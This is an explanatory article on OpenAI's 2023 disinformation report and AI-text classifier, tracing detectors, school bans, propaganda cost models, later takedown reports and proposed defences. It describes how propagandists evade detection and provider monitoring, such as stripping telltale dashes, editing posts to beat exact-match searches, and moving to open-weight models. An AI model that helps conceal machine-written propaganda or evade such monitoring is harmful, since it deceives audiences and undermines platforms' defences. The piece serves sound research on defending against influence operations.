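# OpenAI's January 2023 disinformation report and AI text classifier

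## Why OpenAI published both documents in January 2023

In January 2023 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, published two documents about the misuse of machine-written text. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a long report on propaganda by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), appeared on 11 January. Its six authors came from OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Internet Observatory. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), a short post by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Lama Ahmad, Scott Aaronson and Jan Leike, followed on 31 January. It introduced a free web tool for recognising AI-written text, which OpenAI withdrew on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

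The disinformation report came at the end of almost four years of research, at OpenAI and elsewhere, on how people might misuse AI that writes text. OpenAI released the classifier after two months of alarm in schools over ChatGPT.

### Basic terms

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write new text on request. The training task can be very simple. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, only to predict the next word from the words before it.

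Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition covers true messages as well as false ones, so a network of fake accounts that spreads accurate news stories counts if the people behind it hide who they are. Those people, whom the report calls "propagandists", can be governments, firms for hire or lone individuals. Some operations try to persuade, while others try to stir up people who already agree or distract an audience from an unwelcome story. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake personas on Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston.

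A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here human-written and AI-written text. Its true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that it flags as AI-written, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Suppose a teacher runs 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, through a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the AI-written essays and 45 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. About a third of the 140 flagged essays are therefore the students' own work, even though both rates sound good. That share would be larger if fewer students had used AI.

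### From GPT-2 to the report

OpenAI has worried publicly about machine-written propaganda since 14 February 2019, when *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could continue a prompt for a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or fill social media with abusive and faked posts.

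*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI wanted the nine months to study the risks and to let the public get used to the idea that a machine might have written what they were reading. From November, GPT-2 was fully open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it without OpenAI seeing how they used it.

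Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums for misuse during the delay and found people discussing it, along with a handful of stated plans, but nobody building anything. This kind of search catches amateurs who talk in the open but, as they acknowledged, would miss a government's staff working in private. Meanwhile, the case for withholding the model was getting weaker, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Outside partners also tested the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further, on a narrow set of texts) on four kinds of extremist writing and got synthetic propaganda for each. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72. The small gap made OpenAI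 more willing to release the full model.

OpenAI published a detector alongside the full, 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. In a test on 5,000 new passages of each kind, roughly 350 words long, the detector classified about 95% correctly. Its accuracy fell below 90% on passages shorter than about 70 words. Accuracy also depended on how GPT-2 had chosen its words. Some versions of the detector were trained only on text in which GPT-2 chose among its 40 most likely next words, and they did no better than chance on text in which it chose more freely. Training on more varied samples fixed most of this problem, but only for GPT-2 and only when nobody was trying to fool the detector. When Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy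 of an earlier, simpler detector dropped to 76%.

OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work alone. In August 2019 it had said a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. The example of the 1,000 essays shows why, since a false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the number of wrongly flagged essays from 45 to about one. Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models grew. Three years before ChatGPT, they recommended also using metadata, such as how long a text took to write, and named the education system as a place that might need it.

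GPT-3 followed in 2020, and this time OpenAI tightly restricted access to the model. It gave a team at CSET free access to find out what a propagandist could do with it. The resulting study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, 2021), came out on 19 May 2021, and Axios covered it that morning in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021).

The CSET team tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It excelled at the simplest, writing many different short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It did well at expanding a headline into a medium-length story, and reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a chosen slant, though that test was small. It easily copied the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but CSET could not tell how potential followers would have responded to the results. For the other two tasks,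 writing messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups and changing people's minds, the team paired the model with a human editor. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. People might well react less to the same messages in a crowded feed than in a survey.

Buchanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in a disinformation campaign but would let them produce far more. Because its writing was so hard to distinguish from human writing, they advised defenders to target the infrastructure that spreads the messages, such as fake accounts, rather than try to determine who or what wrote them. The classifier OpenAI released twenty months later instead used the text itself to estimate whether AI had written it.

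Two members of the CSET team, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, later co-wrote the January 2023 report. Its immediate starting point was a two-day workshop in October 2021, for which the organisers circulated a white paper and brought together 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning. They included Miles Brundage, Ariel Herbert-Voss and Alex Newhouse, who had worked on the GPT-2 release report, and Connor Leahy, who had replicated GPT-2 as a student and then decided not to publish the copy. Months of further research followed. *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary on Stanford's website, puts the whole effort at more than a year.

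The six authors divide among the three institutions like this:

| Author | Institution on the title page | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Josh A. Goldstein | CSET and Stanford Internet Observatory | Began the work at Stanford, continued it at CSET |
| Girish Sastry | OpenAI | |
| Micah Musser | CSET | Co-author of the 2021 study |
| Renée DiResta | Stanford Internet Observatory | |
| Matthew Gentzel | OpenAI | A contractor there; later at Longview Philanthropy |
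| Katerina Sedova | CSET | Co-author of the 2021 study; later in US government service |

The six write that the report does not represent a consensus of the workshop's participants, and they call the exercise "inherently speculative". They also admit that their backgrounds may have biased it, since several of them worked for AI developers and they did not represent many of the communities that disinformation campaigns might target. This admission matters because a company that sells access to language models has a commercial stake in which restrictions governments choose. Goldstein and colleagues endorse none of the measures they compare, which limits how much that stake could have biased their advice, but it could still have affected which measures they thought of and how they described them.

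When it announced the report, OpenAI said it wanted researchers to analyse the threat and outline defences before anyone used language models for influence operations at scale. The announcement came six weeks after ChatGPT opened to the public.

### ChatGPT and the schools

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview to collect users' feedback. It described the model as conversational, able to answer follow-up questions and admit its mistakes (OpenAI, 2022). ChatGPT could also write a school essay in seconds, and within weeks teachers were finding such essays in students' work.

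One early case that drew wide attention involved Darren Hick, a philosophy professor at Furman University in South Carolina. He had assigned a 500-word take-home essay on David Hume and the paradox of horror, the puzzle of why people enjoy what frightens them. One student submitted an answer that was fluent and confident but thoroughly wrong about Hume, and admitted to using ChatGPT. In Axios' *Professor warns about chatbot cheating* (2022), published on 26 December, Hick warned colleagues to expect "a flood" and said that proving what such students had done was a bigger problem than catching them. Ordinary plagiarism software is little help because it looks for copied passages, and ChatGPT composes new ones.

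School districts had already begun to block ChatGPT. Los Angeles did so in December, to protect "academic honesty" while it weighed the risks and benefits. Seattle blocked it on all school devices the same month, then restored access for teachers. New York City, the largest district in the country, confirmed its block on 3 January 2023. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that the district cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of what ChatGPT wrote. Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT* reports that the block began in December at schools' request. It covered only the department's devices and networks, so students could still use ChatGPT on their phones.

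Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT* surveyed other large districts that week and found that Baltimore County had also blocked the site on student devices, while Chicago and Philadelphia had not. In late January, Sciences Po in France banned ChatGPT for coursework and threatened to expel students who broke the rule. Some bans were short-lived. New York dropped its ban in May 2023 (Klein, 2023). But in September 2026, Los Angeles blocked students' access to generative AI tools on district devices (Dale, 2026).

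Teachers who wanted to check an essay for AI writing in December 2022 had few tools, and some used the detector that OpenAI had built for GPT-2 in 2019. New York Post's *Professor catches student cheating with ChatGPT* (2022) reports that Hick ran the suspect essay through software from ChatGPT's makers and got a 99.9% match. The software was the GPT-2 detector, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had made available online. In January, Education Week (2023) still described it as one of the free options for teachers. The match was correct in Hick's case, but the 99.9% figure deserved little trust. The detector had not been trained on ChatGPT text, and its confidence score did not mean that the chance of error was one in a thousand. Hugging Face's *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*, the page that documents the model, now warns against using it on ChatGPT text to accuse students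 of misconduct.

New detectors arrived quickly. Edward Tian, a 22-year-old computer science student at Princeton, put one called GPTZero online on 2 January 2023, and more than 30,000 people tried it within a week, enough to crash it. Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote* (2023) explains its two measures. Perplexity is how difficult the words of a text are for a language model to predict, and a low score suggests that a machine wrote it. Burstiness is how much the sentences vary, since people tend to mix long and short ones more than language models do. Neither measure identifies an author, because a person who writes plain, even, predictable prose will also score low on both. Tian acknowledged that the app made mistakes.

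By now OpenAI was under pressure to offer its own way to identify AI-written text. Asked about New York's ban, a spokesperson told Government Technology that the company was "already developing mitigations" to help anyone identify ChatGPT's writing. One candidate was a text watermark, a statistical pattern added to a model's word choices as it generates text, which matching software can later detect. Aaronson, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had revealed in December that the company was working on one. On 31 January, OpenAI instead released the classifier, which didn't require text to be watermarked and so could at least be tried on the output of other companies' models.

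The post listed automated misinformation campaigns first among the deceptions a good classifier might help counter, ahead of academic dishonesty and chatbots posing as people. Reporters nonetheless treated the classifier as a tool for schools. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) described a company trying to shed a reputation for helping students cheat. OpenAI said it released the tool, which it knew to be unreliable, to learn whether imperfect detectors were useful. Some schools hoped for more, and Devin Page, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district, expected districts like Calvert County's to unblock ChatGPT eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place. Leike, who led the company's alignment team, told the same reporters that nobody should rely on the tool alone when making a decision.

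## How the report expected language models to change influence operations

The disinformation report describes plausible futures without giving probabilities. OpenAI announced it under the title *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, but Goldstein and colleagues write that their projections are "not intended as explicit forecasts". They come closest to a firm prediction in their "high confidence judgment" that language models will be useful for influence operations. That is a fairly safe claim, since language models could be useful by saving propagandists time, even without winning them a larger audience.

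Goldstein and colleagues also made more specific predictions, which are easier to check. They grouped them using the disinformation researcher Camille François's framework, which separates a campaign's actors, behaviour and content. They expected more actors to run campaigns and firms that sell propaganda to become more important. They thought campaigns would grow, existing tactics such as testing messages would get cheaper, and new ones such as one-to-one chatbots would appear. They also expected messages to become more persuasive and harder to spot.

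### Open questions in January 2023

The extent of these changes depended on what Goldstein and colleagues called "critical unknowns", developments they could not predict. Ordinary research might produce models with new persuasive abilities that nobody had planned. Models trained specifically for influence might work better than general ones. Governments might invest heavily in language models or agree not to use them for propaganda.

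Another unknown was when easy-to-use tools would reach the public. In 2022, according to the report, no free website let people generate state-of-the-art text at scale, and using GPT-3 for propaganda required adjusting the wording of each request. The report expected a simpler tool to attract propagandists who knew nothing about machine learning. Similarly, fake faces had become common in influence operations after websites began offering them to anyone online.

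ChatGPT, released six weeks before the report, came close to being that tool, but OpenAI could monitor how people used it and block their access.

### The cost of a post

The report expected wider use of language models largely because of cost. If a propagandist pays staff w dollars an hour and each of them writes H posts an hour, a human-written post costs w/H dollars.

With a language model, the staff review drafts instead of writing posts. If each person earns w an hour and reviews R drafts an hour, reviewing one draft costs w/R. Generating a draft costs c, and a share p of the drafts is good enough to use, so a usable post takes 1/p drafts on average and costs (c + w/R)/p.

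For a freely available model, or one that serves many campaigns, c falls to little more than the price of electricity. Ignoring it leaves w/(R × p). The model saves money when this is less than w/H, which rearranges to:

R/H > 1/p

In the time needed to write one post, a person must be able to review more drafts than it takes to find a usable one. The wage cancels out, so the condition is the same for low-paid and highly paid staff.

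A writer who earns $15 an hour and produces 10 posts an hour costs $1.50 per post. If the same person can review 100 model-written drafts an hour, each review costs 15 cents. If a quarter of the drafts are usable, a post takes four reviews on average and costs 60 cents. The model would still save money if only slightly more than 10% of its drafts were usable.

Micah Musser, one of the report's six authors, later estimated figures for this comparison in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). He used job adverts and press reports about Russian operations to estimate pay at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of 44 cents a post. Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists review text than write it, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 times from studies of programmers using AI assistants.

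Across 10,000 random combinations of these figures, a model became worth using on average once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about reviewing speed. If people review only twice as fast as they write, about half the drafts must be usable for the model to be worth using.

Musser estimated that if 75% of a model's drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, more than two-thirds of the cost of writing them. The 95% range runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Several governments have operated on this scale. Musser estimated that in roughly three years Twitter removed about 17 million tweets from campaigns tied to Serbia, and as many from campaigns tied to Saudi Arabia. But the calculation covers only the text, and keeping a large network of fake accounts running often costs more than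 writing its posts.

Musser also considered which model a propagandist would choose. Training a large model from scratch, for about $4.6 million, would save money only after roughly 410 million posts. After about 130,000 posts, adapting an open-weight model for $600 would cost less than evading a commercial provider's monitoring. Open-weight models also limit how much monitoring can raise a propagandist's costs. If one is available that performs slightly worse than the commercial model, monitoring adds at most about $740,000, on average, to the cost of 10 million posts.

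Some of the later evidence fits this analysis. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. According to those reports, the operators ran existing Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines. But OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, exposed two other Chinese campaigns whose operators wrote their posts with ChatGPT, where OpenAI could see them. Musser had allowed that propagandists might settle for whatever was easiest to use rather than look for the cheapest option.

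### Who runs the campaigns

Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to let smaller players run campaigns, and they knew of two people who had shown how. In 2019 a Harvard medical student used GPT-2 to write comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers could not tell them from human-written comments. Another researcher fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from the message board 4chan and had it post there more than 30,000 times in three days.

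Goldstein and colleagues also expected automation to give propaganda firms an advantage. Restrictions on who may use a model do little to stop these firms, because a marketing company can get access for its legitimate work.

OpenAI has repeatedly caught such firms running influence operations. A marketing company seems to have run the Russian campaign targeting Africa and the UK that OpenAI described in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a for-hire operator in Pakistan had worked on a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT translate a list of services for clients and edit a proposal for what appeared to be election interference in Africa. The user's most ambitious project had a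 budget of up to $600,000 a year. A private technology company that worked for provincial governments probably ran one of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June.

It is less clear that AI caused this. Goldstein and colleagues noted that political actors were already turning to such firms. Musser cites an estimate that governments paid these firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020, well before ChatGPT was released.

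There is also little evidence so far that propagandists have become more numerous and varied. The cult leader's defenders are an unusual case, but most of the others worked from Russia, China or Iran, where influence operations were common long before language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks since February 2024, but these include scams and hacking as well as propaganda, and an increase could simply mean that the company had got better at finding them.

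### How operators use the models

Goldstein and colleagues cited a field experiment by Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner as evidence that machine-written text could pass as public opinion. Kreps and Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, to 7,132 state legislators. On some topics the legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable. A legislator who judges opinion by the volume of mail could therefore mistake one person's campaign for thousands of constituents. However, a reply does not show that the email changed anyone's mind.

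The best evidence on scale from a real campaign comes from DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted AI tools, and found that it published more afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects. This is only one site, and something else may have changed at the same time, but the result fits the cost comparison.

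There are also signs that testing is getting cheaper. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the operators of one Chinese campaign had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also used it to write up a plan for Facebook that included repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences.

Persuasive chatbots have been slower to appear in propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues took the idea seriously because researchers had found that talking to a chatbot could affect people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In OpenAI's February report, however, the people using a chatbot this way were romance scammers, probably in Cambodia. Their chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and chatted with Indonesian men before sending them to Telegram, where human operators took over much of the conversation. Fraud may have come first because a scammer can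 earn thousands of dollars from a single victim, while a propagandist usually needs to reach many people.

Office work is one of the most common uses operators make of ChatGPT, but it was not among the changes that Goldstein and colleagues listed. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operatives targeting Latin America who used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University and co-wrote the DCWeekly study, said the shortcut "helped get them caught".

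### Whether the text is harder to spot and more persuasive

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda harder to detect by writing something new each time and correcting the misused idioms that reveal a foreign writer. Propagandists who need thousands of posts have often copied and pasted the same ones, and investigators have found many campaigns by searching for the repeats. Copying can also raise suspicion in longer articles. Russian military intelligence once ran a news site about Syria under invented journalists' names, and an editor at another publication grew suspicious after noticing that these journalists were plagiarising one another.

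The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 supports the prediction about language. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. Linvill told NPR that a similar operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. However, at least one of the writers posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that anyone can join, so not every placement required fooling an editor.

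Machine-written text can also leave clues. Some operators asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers associate with AI, or removed them afterwards. OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian news site where removing the dashes had garbled the text. OpenAI could also match published posts to its own records of what ChatGPT had written. This is a powerful way to find campaigns, but it works only if the operators use OpenAI's models.

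Goldstein and colleagues relied mainly on survey experiments for evidence about persuasion. In one, GPT-3's propaganda articles were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. Later work agrees. Wack and colleagues showed people DCWeekly articles from before and after the site adopted AI, and found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Producing more articles of the same quality helps a propagandist, but less than the "more persuasive" messages that Goldstein and colleagues thought possible would.

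Conversation may be more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy increased it by up to 27%. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less.

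These results suggest that specialised training helps, which was uncertain in January 2023, so a propagandist with a modest open-weight model could gain a lot from adapting it. They count against the idea, also uncertain then, that personalised articles would be especially effective. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would not bother most propagandists. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a propagandist has to get a stranger to start a conversation and stay in it.

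### Whether anyone sees it

The main difficulty for the campaigns OpenAI has exposed has been reaching an audience. The table shows eight from 2026, including one in August described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Campaign and month of exposure | Main uses of ChatGPT | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina, February | Articles, translations, batches of comments | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites |
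| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa, February | Social media posts and long articles, many under a fake academic's name | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites |
| Rybar, February | Posts, comments, translations | One tweet with over 150,000 views; no mainstream news coverage found |
| Two Chinese campaigns, one on US data centres and one on tariffs, June | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement |
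| Fake Russian think tank, August | Promotional posts | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Russian operation in Latin America, October | Internal reports, some forged documents | Official denials; a response from a member of the European Parliament |
| Iranian fake journalists, October | Polishing articles, pitching editors, comments | Nearly 100 articles published; comments drew little attention |

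The campaigns that went furthest got their stories into established outlets rather than relying on fake accounts. In one campaign, according to NPR, Russian operatives claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Polish news report about one such event led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI called the campaign the widest-reaching operation it had found. AI-generated material played a minor part, and the deception would have been possible without it.

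Sceptics have argued since the early cases that writing the text was never the hard part of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of any campaign it had caught. In an interview carried by LAist, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said that AI helps with volume and translation but not with distribution.

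For example, one prompt produced seven Rybar tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. Follower counts probably explain most of the difference. But ChatGPT wrote all six, so the comparison cannot show whether human-written tweets would have done better or worse.

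Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand is another limit. Most people consume little misinformation, they write, and those who want it can already find plenty, so producing more should change little. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study that gives this some support. It found that interacting with accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency had no substantial effect on the political attitudes of American Twitter users in late 2017. Goldstein and colleagues also note that better models may add little to a campaign that only needs a flood of short posts to distract people.

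The main reply to the sceptics is that the campaigns people have caught may not be typical. OpenAI is most likely to find operators careless enough to write their internal reports in ChatGPT, and it can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. ChatGPT refused to help an operator plan a Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the same operator later asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. OpenAI then found a few of the campaign's posts, most with no engagement, but acknowledged that it had probably missed others. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that people do little harm with its products.

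A more careful operator could place a popular story without anyone learning who wrote it. The low view counts are therefore good evidence that producing text cheaply is not enough to attract an audience, but much weaker evidence about propagandists who already have an audience and know how to conceal their involvement.

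## The defences the report compared

According to Goldstein and colleagues, a propagandist needs four things to use a language model successfully: a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to that model, a way to distribute the text, and an audience. Defenders can intervene at each of these points. Developers can build models differently, or governments can limit who builds them. AI companies can make finished models harder to misuse or steal. Social media platforms can stop fake accounts from spreading the text, and schools can teach people to judge what they read.

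Goldstein and colleagues call this a kill chain, a military term for the steps an attack has to complete. Breaking any one step should stop the attack, but a propagandist who loses one model can often switch to another or hire people to write. Measures aimed at models may therefore stop the use of AI without stopping the campaign.

The report compares 14 mitigations, measures that might reduce the use of language models in influence operations or the effect of what they write.

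| Stage | Mitigation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Make models' output more detectable | Technically hard; developers must coordinate |
| | Make models stick more closely to facts | True statements can also mislead |
| | Spread altered text online so that models trained on it write detectably | May not work for text; developers can filter it out |
| | Restrict the collection of training data | Needs strong political will; affects only some countries |
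| | Control access to AI hardware | Could raise international tensions and hurt legitimate firms |
| Access to the model | Restrict who can use models and for what | Companies must coordinate |
| | Agree new norms for releasing models | Cannot recall models already public |
| | Close security holes | Stops only theft and tampering |
| Distributing the text | Have platforms and AI companies identify AI text together | Misses encrypted and uncooperative platforms |
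| | Require proof that a person is posting | Determined operators can get round it |
| | Protect public consultations from fake comments | Could discourage real people from commenting |
| | Adopt standards for recording where content came from | Needs coordination across the internet |
| Influencing the audience | Teach media literacy | Could reduce trust in genuine content |
| | Give readers AI tools for checking content | Tools may be biased; people may rely on them too much |

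Some of these measures could backfire. A more truthful model might help propagandists, because most successful campaigns build on something true. A fake account that passes a test for being human may look more trustworthy. If teachers warn that anyone online could be a bot, people may use the warning to dismiss arguments they dislike.

Other measures have practical limits. Provenance standards attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits, but anyone who copies text out of the file leaves the record behind. Hardware controls would be hard to enforce. Goldstein and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 0.5% of the world's cloud computing power could train a model 200 times larger than the largest then in existence. Regulators would struggle to notice such a project or to distinguish it from a climate simulation.

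Public consultations were already vulnerable to fake comments without AI. In 2017, companies sent the US telecommunications regulator millions of comments under the names of real customers. The comments followed a standard text with synonyms swapped in, which made them easier to link to each other than comments written by a language model would have been.

### The four tests

Goldstein and colleagues assessed each mitigation for technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and impact. Technical feasibility is whether the mitigation could work, leaving politics aside. Social feasibility depends on whether one organisation can act alone, whether it has a reason to, and whether existing laws and industry standards allow it. Downside risk is the harm a mitigation might do, such as censorship or bias against particular languages and opinions. Impact is how far the mitigation would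 reduce the threat if adopted.

A measure can do very well on one test and badly on the rest. Removing all AI-written text from the internet, for example, would have an enormous impact, but nobody could do it. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less.

Closing security holes comes close to passing all four tests. A company can do much of it alone, and Goldstein and colleagues saw no obvious downside. But it helps only if companies' private models are better for propaganda than the ones anyone can download.

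### Restricting access

A company that runs a model on its own computers can ask customers to state their purpose, sell only to institutions it trusts, limit how much text each customer generates, or refuse certain requests. It can also forbid customers from building apps that let the public send the model whatever requests they like. Companies were already doing some of this in 2022, so the main obstacle was not technical.

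Restrictions work only if most companies adopt them. Suppose five companies sell equally good models and four of them vet their customers. Those four pay for the vetting and lose some legitimate business, while a propagandist signs up with the fifth. All five might prefer that everyone vetted, but each gains by leaving the work to the others, which is a collective action problem. OpenAI had once reviewed how customers planned to use its models, then moved to a faster, more automated sign-up.

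Restrictions also concentrate power in a few companies and shut out some people with good uses for a model. Their impact depends on how good open-weight models are, since nobody can vet who uses those. Goldstein and colleagues thought restrictions could still deny propagandists some savings as long as closed models were significantly better. That gap has since narrowed, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best closed ones. Even a weaker model may be good enough for short social media posts.

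In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became Japan's prime minister. The user proposed posting negative comments, sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that followed most of the same plan.

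OpenAI concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The posts it found did not seem to come from its models, although one account on the art site Pixiv had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI could not confirm the user's claims about DeepSeek and Qwen, or establish which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT in the Takaichi campaign. The user also claimed that one province had 300 people working on influence operations, who could presumably have written the plan themselves.

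The refusal seems to have delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. Strict vetting might have kept this user out, but then OpenAI would never have seen the status reports. This is a reason to monitor suspicious users as well as refuse their requests.

Propagandists can also move between closed models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported on two groups, apparently from China, that seemed to have used or tried to use another American company's models as well as OpenAI's.

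### Tracing posts together

AI companies could instead let people use their models but keep copies of what the models write. A platform that suspects a group of accounts is fake would send the accounts' posts to an AI company, which would search its records for the same text. A match would identify the customer. The company could then check what else that customer had generated and alert other platforms, which might find fake accounts they had missed.

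The simplest search looks for exact copies, usually by comparing short codes computed from each text. Changing one word changes the code, so a careful propagandist can easily evade this search. Searching for close matches catches edited posts but also finds more coincidental matches. Goldstein and colleagues thought close matches could still give convincing evidence across a large campaign.

Goldstein and colleagues judged the idea feasible for public posts but perhaps not for encrypted channels, such as those on WhatsApp. It would need many separate agreements between AI companies and platforms, and the researchers expected sites such as Parler and Gab not to cooperate. However, it burdens honest customers much less than vetting does, so companies have less reason to avoid it. The researchers saw few downsides if the detection was accurate. They could have included privacy among them, since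 a company that stores everything its customers generate has a lot of sensitive material to protect.

OpenAI now does part of this work in public. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, published on 14 February 2024, OpenAI announced that it had worked with Microsoft to identify five hacking groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and had closed their accounts. A report on covert influence operations followed on 30 May. OpenAI has kept publishing such reports, including *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), which covers the Russian campaign in Latin America and the Iranian fake journalists.

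Two of the 2026 cases support the idea of tracing. In the Rybar case, OpenAI matched ChatGPT's output to posts by accounts on X and Telegram that declared no connection to Rybar. In August, OpenAI investigated AI-generated social media posts and found a much broader operation built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website carried copied and misattributed academic work. Goldstein and colleagues had hoped that one match would lead to the discovery of a wider operation in this way.

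The cases also show the limits of matching. OpenAI could not confirm how the Rybar user's text had reached the other accounts. Platforms have information that AI companies lack about who runs an account, so their help could settle such questions. Tracing AI text also does not help against text that people wrote. Antoniuk reports that the Russian campaign in Latin America ran a fake research centre, and that much of what the centre published seemed to be original work by local staff who did not know who employed them.

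### Making text detectable

Matching works only if a company keeps copies and is willing to search them. Developers could instead build models whose writing anyone with the right software can recognise. Goldstein and colleagues describe how researchers at Meta made a model's output identifiable by imperceptibly changing as little as 1% of the images used to train it. Nobody knew whether this would work for text. Developers might also adjust a finished model to leave a pattern in its text, much like a watermark.

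Such a pattern is hard to detect in a short post. Suppose a model takes 55% of its words from one half of the dictionary, while people take 50% from each half. A 40-word post by the model will contain about 22 words from the favoured half, compared with about 20 in a human post. But chance typically moves the count by about three words either way, so a two-word difference is very weak evidence that a model wrote the post.

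If an investigator has 250 of these posts, or 10,000 words, the model will have used about 5,500 words from the favoured half, where human writers would have used about 5,000. Chance typically moves the total by only about 50, so the pattern is obvious. The difference grows in proportion to the number of words, n, while the chance variation grows only with √n.

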